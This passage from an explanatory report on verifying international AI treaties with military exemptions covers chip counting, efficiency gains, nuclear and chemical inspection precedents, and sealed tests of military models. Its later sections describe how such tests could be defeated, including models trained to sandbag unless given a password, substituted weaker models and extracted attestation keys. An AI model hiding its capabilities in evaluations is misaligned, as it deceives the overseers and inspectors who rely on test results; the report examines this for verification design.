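Scher and colleagues make some allowance for secrecy. Sites that are sensitive for national security could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. In the commentary, they acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries might think lighter checks unfair. They still insist that someone verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites.

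The draft's voting rules weaken this considerably. Inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site only if a council, at first made up of only the United States and China, agrees unanimously. Each member can also veto decisions by the technical staff. The United States would be legally bound by the limit on training but could still block a surprise inspection of an American base, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The other side would have to rely on its own intelligence and, as a last resort, on sanctions or the military strikes that the draft permits.

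The other proposals cover armed forces in less detail. Baker and colleagues include restrictions on frontier models specialised for military purposes among the rules their methods might verify, but caution that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks. Their framework depends on accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips in a country, so exempting a data centre would make that accounting incomplete. The summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes excluding facilities that could not support a large training run, for instance because they have too few AI chips. This exclusion depends on a facility's equipment, not its owner, so a large military data centre would not qualify.

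*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes secret state data centres as the hardest problem for a ban on some kinds of AI research. Its main text does not discuss data centres that a government declares but keeps closed to inspectors.

None of these proposals was written to work around a military exemption. They mostly assume that governments have become worried enough about AI to accept deep inspections, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Drafters who borrow these methods for a civilian-only agreement cannot assume they will work as well.

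### How many chips an army would need

An example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an army wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at an exempt site.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second | Close to the H100's 989 trillion |
| Utilisation | 40% | Somewhat below the 50% that developers commonly achieve |
| Length of the run | 90 days | Chosen for the example |
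| Power per chip | 1,300 watts | 700 watts for the chip, and an assumed 600 for the rest of the server, networking and cooling |
| Price per chip | About $31,000 | The 2025 price of an H100 |

Each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the army needs about 32,000 chips. They would draw roughly 42 megawatts and cost about $1 billion. The example also assumes that the chips work together without serious breakdowns, and that the army has suitable data and engineers who know how to train such a model.

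A run of this size would have been enough for some of the best models of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A treaty that relied on such estimates might set its limit well above what a frontier model needs.

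The army's share of national computing could be small. In a country with 1 million such chips, 32,000 is about 3%. It is also about 2% of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. Inspectors could correctly account for 97% of the country's chips and still be unable to rule out a frontier model on the rest.

The figure of 32,000 is also too high to serve as a safe limit, because an army could use its chips more efficiently or for longer. In their own calculations, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. The 90-day run would then need only about 13,000 chips, and a year-long run about 3,200. An upper bound has to allow for the most efficient and patient army that inspectors think plausible, so it is much looser than the first calculation suggests.

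Besides the finished model's training run, developers need computing power for many experiments to find out which methods work. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An army could avoid some of these experiments by copying published methods, but it would need considerably more computing power than the example allows if it had to discover a leading company's unpublished methods.

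### A copied model needs no training run

An army can use a company's model instead of training its own. If it obtains a copy of Heron, the invented commercial model from earlier examples, it needs only enough chips to run the model, which is far fewer than the company needed to train it. A limit on training compute would not affect the copy, even if Heron were the most capable model in the country.

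Adapting the copy is also cheap. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. On the assumptions above, the army could do that much training in 90 days with 32 chips, which cost about $1 million and would not be visible in satellite images. Counting chips would therefore do little to help a government limit how far armies adapt commercial models.

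But a chip count could still make civilian testing more informative. The earlier upper bound, C_civ + d (the ability of the best civilian model plus the most that adaptation could add), fails if the army has trained a stronger model from scratch. Let K be the ability of the best model that the exempt chips could train from scratch. If the army has no other source of models, then

U = max(K, C_civ + d).

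Suppose C_civ is 62 and d is 5. If the army has so few chips that K is 50, then U is 67, and the country has kept to a limit of 70. If the army has enough chips for K to be 80, then U is 80, and nobody can tell whether the country has kept to the limit. Counting chips would help by ruling out a strong military model that testers had never seen in any form. It would not rule out a model that the army had stolen or received from an ally, or an unreleased commercial model that the agreement did not cover.

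K is also hard to estimate. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Even a perfect chip count, which would give a firm limit on F, would therefore allow only an informed guess about K.

### Counting military chips without asking what they do

A government could let others count the chips in its military data centres while keeping the sites closed. It would declare the number at each site, or only the national military total, without disclosing what the chips are used for. The parties could agree on a maximum number, which would cap the military's training compute without revealing any model, data or mission.

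Inspectors could check the total by subtraction. Let N_all be the number of working chips in the country according to production, import and destruction records, N_civ the number that inspectors have verified at civilian sites, and M the largest number that the records could have missed. The number of exempt chips is then at most

N_all − N_civ + M.

Suppose the records show 1 million chips and inspectors find 985,000 at civilian sites. If the records are complete, the military has at most 15,000 chips. That is too few to finish the run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but enough to finish it in about six months. If smuggling could have added another 2% to the total, the military could have up to 35,000 chips, enough for the 90-day run. Nuclear material accounting has the same problem, because a small percentage error in a large total can hide a significant amount.

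Counting chips at the gate would avoid much of this error. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside certain missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles as they left. At a military data centre, inspectors could count sealed crates of chips going in and worn-out chips coming out. They would need to be there from the start or have other evidence of how many chips were already inside.

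A site's electricity supply provides a further check on its chip count. A 7-megawatt supply cannot run more than 10,000 H100s at full speed, even if all the power goes to the chips. But a newer chip may do twice as much work with the same electricity, so the same supply could support the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. The agreement would have to count computing power as well as chips, and revise its figures as chips improved.

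The limit on the army would also have to cover computing that it rents. Otherwise, an army with 5,000 chips of its own could rent 30,000 more in a commercial data centre and train a model on them. Compute accounting at civilian sites could reveal an undeclared training run, and the agreement could count any run for the army towards the military total. Chips that the army rented abroad would go uncounted unless the host country had joined the agreement.

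Finally, the parties would need to control the supply of new chips. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China jointly cap the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The cap would keep a government from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement. But it would be extremely expensive for the chip industry, and China would have reason to fear that it would preserve the American lead.

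Armies might accept a count of their chips more readily than a test of their models. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a list of sites could also be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, because other governments could disable them more easily, but armies would probably see this as a reason to refuse. Declaring a national total without locations would reduce the danger, but inspectors could check it only by subtracting the chips they count elsewhere from the country's overall supply.

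Even if a cap on military chips did not restrict training, it would still help by limiting how many copies of a model an army can run at once. An army with 1,000 chips might have an excellent hacking model, but it could not use it against as many targets at once as an army with 100,000 chips.

### How quickly the limit would loosen

The same number of chips can train a better model each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued and the army could use the new methods, it would need about 5,400 chips after one year to match the model that had needed 32,000, and about 900 after two. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, which gives about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two.

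This makes detection much harder. The times below are for a model that would take 10^26 operations with today's methods, assuming the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as before. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' assessment of how well satellite and aerial images can reveal sites of each size.

| Chips at the site | Time needed today | After one year of sixfold progress | After two years | Satellite and aerial images |
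|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 1 day | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years | Not useful |

At first, anyone who wants to train this model within a year needs a site that satellites can probably find. Two years later, 1,000 chips would be enough, and satellites might well miss them. To keep the army at the same level, the parties would have to cut its chip allowance to a sixth every year, from 3,000 to 500 and then to about 80. Defence ministries are unlikely to agree to that, particularly if they also need the chips for weather forecasts or for running their existing models.

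The later columns are the least certain. Progress may slow down, and Scher cites research showing that some of the most important improvements have different effects in large and small training runs. A method that greatly reduces the computing needed in a data centre with 100,000 chips may reduce it much less in one with 100. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

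MIRI's draft would deal with this by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher lists 28 ways governments could enforce such a ban, of which whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem the most promising for finding secret projects. The task is difficult because early research needs so little equipment. In a study that Scher cites, about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop.

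A military exemption would make the ban much harder to enforce. One of Scher's better ideas is to review the code of every training run on large, monitored clusters. With that review in place, a secret team might still invent a new method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use the method at full scale without inspectors noticing. An exempt military data centre would give that team a large cluster where nobody reviews the code. The ban would also deter military researchers much less, since they would be following orders and would not expect to go to prison.

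Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computing can hold indefinitely. They would use the delay it creates to study new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. In the example, an army restricted to 1,000 chips could match today's frontier with a 90-day training run after about two years if progress is sixfold a year, or about three years if it is threefold. The army could reach that level much sooner by copying a civilian model.

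## Checking secret military systems without revealing them

Governments can let inspectors check a secret system without opening it to them, instead of excluding it completely. They agree on a narrow question, let a machine examine the system, and show the inspectors only the answer. The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years developing this method for plutonium from nuclear weapons, and researchers have since proposed a version for AI models.

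### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they needed. In 1993 the United States placed two tonnes of it under voluntary IAEA safeguards, but could have taken it back at any time. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, aimed to make such arrangements permanent. But some of the plutonium was still in weapon components, whose mass and composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others build a bomb, so the IAEA's international inspectors could not see design details even if both countries were willing to show them.

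Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators first had to decide how much to verify. The parties could have accepted only unclassified material, which would have been easy, or tried to prove that each object was a particular model of warhead, which would have endangered many more secrets. They chose to confirm that a secret object contained weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it was part of a warhead.

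Under the resulting plan, staff would put a closed container into a large shielded box. Detectors in the box would record gamma rays and neutrons from the container, and computers would use these readings to answer three questions. Is there plutonium inside? Is there less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which indicates weapons-grade material? Is the mass above an agreed threshold? For each question, the inspector would see a green light for yes or a red light for no.

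Suppose the threshold is 2 kg and the component contains 3 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. All three lights turn green. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kg, but not how much more.

Engineers call the protective equipment around such a measurement an information barrier. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its main parts. Shielding blocks stray electronic signals. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret measurements only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power. The barrier also protects the inspector, because it keeps the host away from the detectors and computers.

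After the measurement, inspectors would seal the container and monitor it in storage. A closed plant would later convert the plutonium into an unclassified form, which inspectors could measure in the ordinary way. The negotiators did not plan to have every container measured. As a working rule, they treated the loss of about 1% of the stock as strategically important and chose sample sizes to detect such a loss. In a store of 1,000 containers, inspectors would have to check about 260 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten emptied containers.

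### Why both sides must trust the box

The host needs to know that the inspection instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspector needs to know that it has not been rigged. Each side's precautions make the other suspicious. An instrument that always showed a green light, for example, would protect the host's secrets but give the inspector no information.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains why the IAEA, the United States and Russia agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. If the IAEA had supplied it, American or Russian specialists would have examined it using methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have had to make sure that they had not altered it. If they had rejected it, they might have refused to explain why or even to return it.

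Testing it was also difficult. Inspectors normally check an instrument by measuring a sample whose contents they know, but the most realistic samples were secret, so they had to use unclassified plutonium that might be quite different. The designers planned an open mode, which would show inspectors all the data from the unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which would show only the yes-or-no results. They separated the security switches from the measuring equipment so that the equipment would work the same way in both modes.

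American engineers built and demonstrated two prototypes in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode also hid the diagnostic data, so the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link to reassure inspectors that the host was not using the display to tamper.

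### Why the scheme was never used

By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and in September 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. The two governments were supposed to negotiate their own agreements with the IAEA but never did, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

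Accounts differ on how close the technology was to being ready. The project's final report found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the work. Mayhew lists authentication of the equipment among the unresolved issues, along with the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year. These accounts can both be right, because the engineers had shown that the measurement was possible but the IAEA had not yet approved an instrument for use. American and Russian scientists kept working on an instrument until 2010 and gave a demonstration that satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

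Inspectors did use a simpler measurement under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Rivals can therefore accept a limited measurement of a secret weapon, at least when the question is narrow and physical.

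### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on human inspectors. Any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to search a site in another member state, including a military base. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the rules for these "challenge inspections" in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

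Suppose one country suspects another of making nerve agent at an air base. The suspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may be a citizen of either country, though the accusing country can send an observer. The suspected country can dispute the boundary of the search area, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. While they wait at the perimeter, they can monitor the exits and take air and soil samples. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the suspected country agrees to more.

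Under managed access, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or allow only one inspector into a sensitive area. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present, which has much the same effect as an information barrier. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. It may not cite national security to conceal a violation, and the inspectors must report how far it cooperated.

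No state had requested a challenge inspection as of July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no later request is publicly known. Governments have preferred other procedures. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records that five European states used a milder one, a request for clarification, in March 2026 and that Russia replied eight days later. The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how effective managed access would be at a secret site whose owner had something to hide.

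Managed access would also work less well for AI than for chemicals. The host can cover a computer without much hindering a search for nerve agent, but inspectors looking for a forbidden model need to know what is on that computer. In 108 hours the host could also delete a model or send it elsewhere over a network, with no residue or departing vehicle for inspectors to detect. Inspectors could use managed access to count chips in a military data centre, but they would need something closer to the plutonium box to test a model.

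### A sealed test for an AI model

The most detailed proposal, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), combines two existing technologies. The first, a cryptographic commitment, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it exposes any later attempt to substitute a different one. The second, confidential computing, uses security features in chips to run a program on secret data without showing the data to either side. Some leading AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have these features.

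Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. An army would probably prefer to keep its model in its own building. A sealed test could run there, but the inspecting state would then have more reason to fear that the host would steal its test questions or manipulate the result.

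This hypothetical test concerns Heron-D, the military version of the commercial model Heron from earlier examples. Two governments have promised not to hold any model that scores above 70 for hacking ability.

1. The army gives the inspectors a fingerprint of Heron-D's weights.
2. The inspectors write 200 hacking tasks and give the army a fingerprint of the file.
3. Both sides review the program that will run the test. They agree that Heron-D will pass if it solves no more than 140 tasks, or 70%.
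4. Each side loads its encrypted file into the sealed computer, which checks both fingerprints.
5. Heron-D attempts the tasks, using an agreed set of tools.
6. It solves 118. The computer displays "pass" and erases its memory.

The inspectors never learn that the number was 118. If they could rely on the result, they would know that Heron-D's ability is at most 70. If every excluded model passed, the same limit would apply to C_ex, the ability of the most capable excluded model.

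A single answer also hides how close the result was. With 200 tasks, a model that would solve 73% of such tasks in the long run would still pass about one time in five by luck. If the parties lowered the pass mark to 129 tasks, a model exactly at the limit would pass only about 5% of the time, but a model that would solve 67%, which is within the limit, would fail about three times in four. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error.

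The AI test is harder to trust than the plutonium test, even if both instruments work perfectly. A host cannot turn the third light green without enough weapons-grade plutonium. An army passes the hacking test if its model scores low enough, so it can cheat by submitting a weaker model or making a strong one underperform. A fail is therefore much better evidence than a pass, because if Heron-D solves 151 suitable tasks, it almost certainly has the ability to solve them.

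### What a pass depends on

The army could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. A fingerprint reveals any change to the file after the army has committed to it, but cannot show that the army chose the right file. To show that, the computers in the classified data centre would have to report which model they were running. Chips with confidential computing can sign such a report. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that using this feature slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

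These signatures are much less reliable when the party that might cheat owns the computer. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted the secret keys that protect such reports, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and connected directly to a server's memory. An army has unlimited physical access to its own servers. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that both sides inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously, but this could put a rival's sensors inside a classified data centre. They suggest research into data centres built in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued.

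Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, could reduce the need to trust the hardware by letting the army prove that an answer came from the fingerprinted weights without revealing them. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If each of the 200 tasks required 100 calls to the model, proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take about seven months, and leading models are far larger. Harack and colleagues consider the technique impractical at scale for now.

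The right model might also underperform, because its developers could train it to hide its hacking ability unless the user enters a password. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover hidden abilities. Harack and colleagues warn that a more effective lock might leave no trace of the ability for such training to strengthen. Inspectors may also have only days to break a lock that the army has years to build.

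Secrecy makes this problem worse. Examiners in an ordinary test read the model's answers and notice if it refuses a task or uses a tool incorrectly, but in a sealed test they see only "pass", which could be the result of a connection failing on the first task. The sealed computer could run agreed checks, retry failed tasks and train a temporary copy of Heron-D to hack better. Even then, a pass would show only that these methods had not raised the score above 70.

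Inspectors would also need to know that there was no Heron-E, because the sealed test provides no evidence about models the army does not submit. Harack and colleagues propose that data centres record commitments to all their computations, so that inspectors could later check whether the army had declared everything. This would cover only known data centres, so it would also require a register of chips. Nobody has demonstrated such a system across a whole country. The army might also build a system that would fail the test by combining models that each pass it, and Harack and colleagues have no firm solution to this.

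Finally, the army must not see the questions, because it could train Heron-D to fail them. This condition has come closest to being demonstrated in practice. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which secure hardware kept the model's owner from seeing the test data and the data's owner from seeing the model. The pilot used public stand-ins for both, so it showed that the method could work but did not test it against a hostile government.

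The army, however, has a good reason to want to see the questions. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. If the inspecting state saw the answer, it would learn how to hide its vehicles. Neutral experts could review the questions, or the sealed computer could replace some of them at random with public ones and check that the test behaved as declared. These measures would make abuse harder but not impossible. The two sides would face the Trilateral Initiative's problem over the questions as well as the instrument.

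### What the host gives away

A sealed test would reveal far less than full white-box access, provided that the seal held and the questions were honest.

| What a rival could learn | Sealed test with one answer | Full white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing | The weights themselves, and possibly a working copy |
| Classified training data | Nothing | Any passages the model has memorised |
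| Hacking ability | Whether the score is above the limit | Detailed scores and examples |
| Ways to make the model fail | Nothing | Inputs calculated from the model's gradients |
| The model's existence | Revealed | Revealed |

The host would have to limit the number of tests as well as the length of each answer. If inspectors could repeat the test with a different pass mark each time, they could ask whether Heron-D scored above 50, then above 25 or 75, and halve the range with every answer. Seven answers would be enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. The same method would reveal the mass of a plutonium component, so the parties need to fix the threshold in advance.

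Harack and colleagues also consider letting human assessors examine parts of the secret data and report only a yes or no for each judgement. Microsoft and Huawei have set a precedent for such access by letting governments study their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But assessors would remember what they saw, so the team suggests banning them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. It also suggests having them live in isolation in extreme cases, but considers this unworkable in most situations.

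### Objections to even a single answer

Several arguments against arms control would also apply to sealed tests. Fujimoto and Benz cite Coe and Vaynman's argument that transparency can expose weaknesses to an enemy. Fujimoto and Benz also cite Schofield (2000), who argues that successful arms control can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power, and Codevilla (2015), who considers arms control futile because it leaves the conflict of interests unchanged.

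The objection about exposed weaknesses applies less to a sealed test than to ordinary inspections, because the test is meant to release only the result. But a rival would still learn from a pass that the army's model scores no higher than 70. A government that relies on uncertainty for deterrence would therefore have reason to refuse even a perfect information barrier. Schofield's and Codevilla's objections would also remain, since neither depends on how much an inspector sees.

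Fujimoto and Benz support AI arms control but are pessimistic about current tools. They argue that participating countries do not yet have a computing system they would all trust to make sensitive measurements. They also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have failed to agree on a formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biological research has both civilian and military uses. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, where they think a few years of serious work could make rules verifiable. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to defeat it.

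### Confirming that a copy is unaltered

Sealed computers could be used much sooner for the easier task of checking whether an army's copy of a commercial model is the same as the public version. The company would supply a fingerprint of Heron, the army would load its copy, and the computer would display "match" or "no match". The inspectors would need no secret questions, and the model could not distort the result by underperforming on purpose. A match would reveal little more than that the army had a copy of Heron.

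Armies often compress a model to run it on fewer chips, which changes the fingerprint, so the computer would have to compress the company's version in the same way before comparing the two. A match would show nothing about the tools and classified documents connected to the model, and inspectors would still need evidence that the army was using the copy it submitted. If the fingerprints matched and inspectors had that evidence, the results of testing the public model would also apply to the army's weights. The parties could then limit the exclusion to models that the government had altered or built itself.
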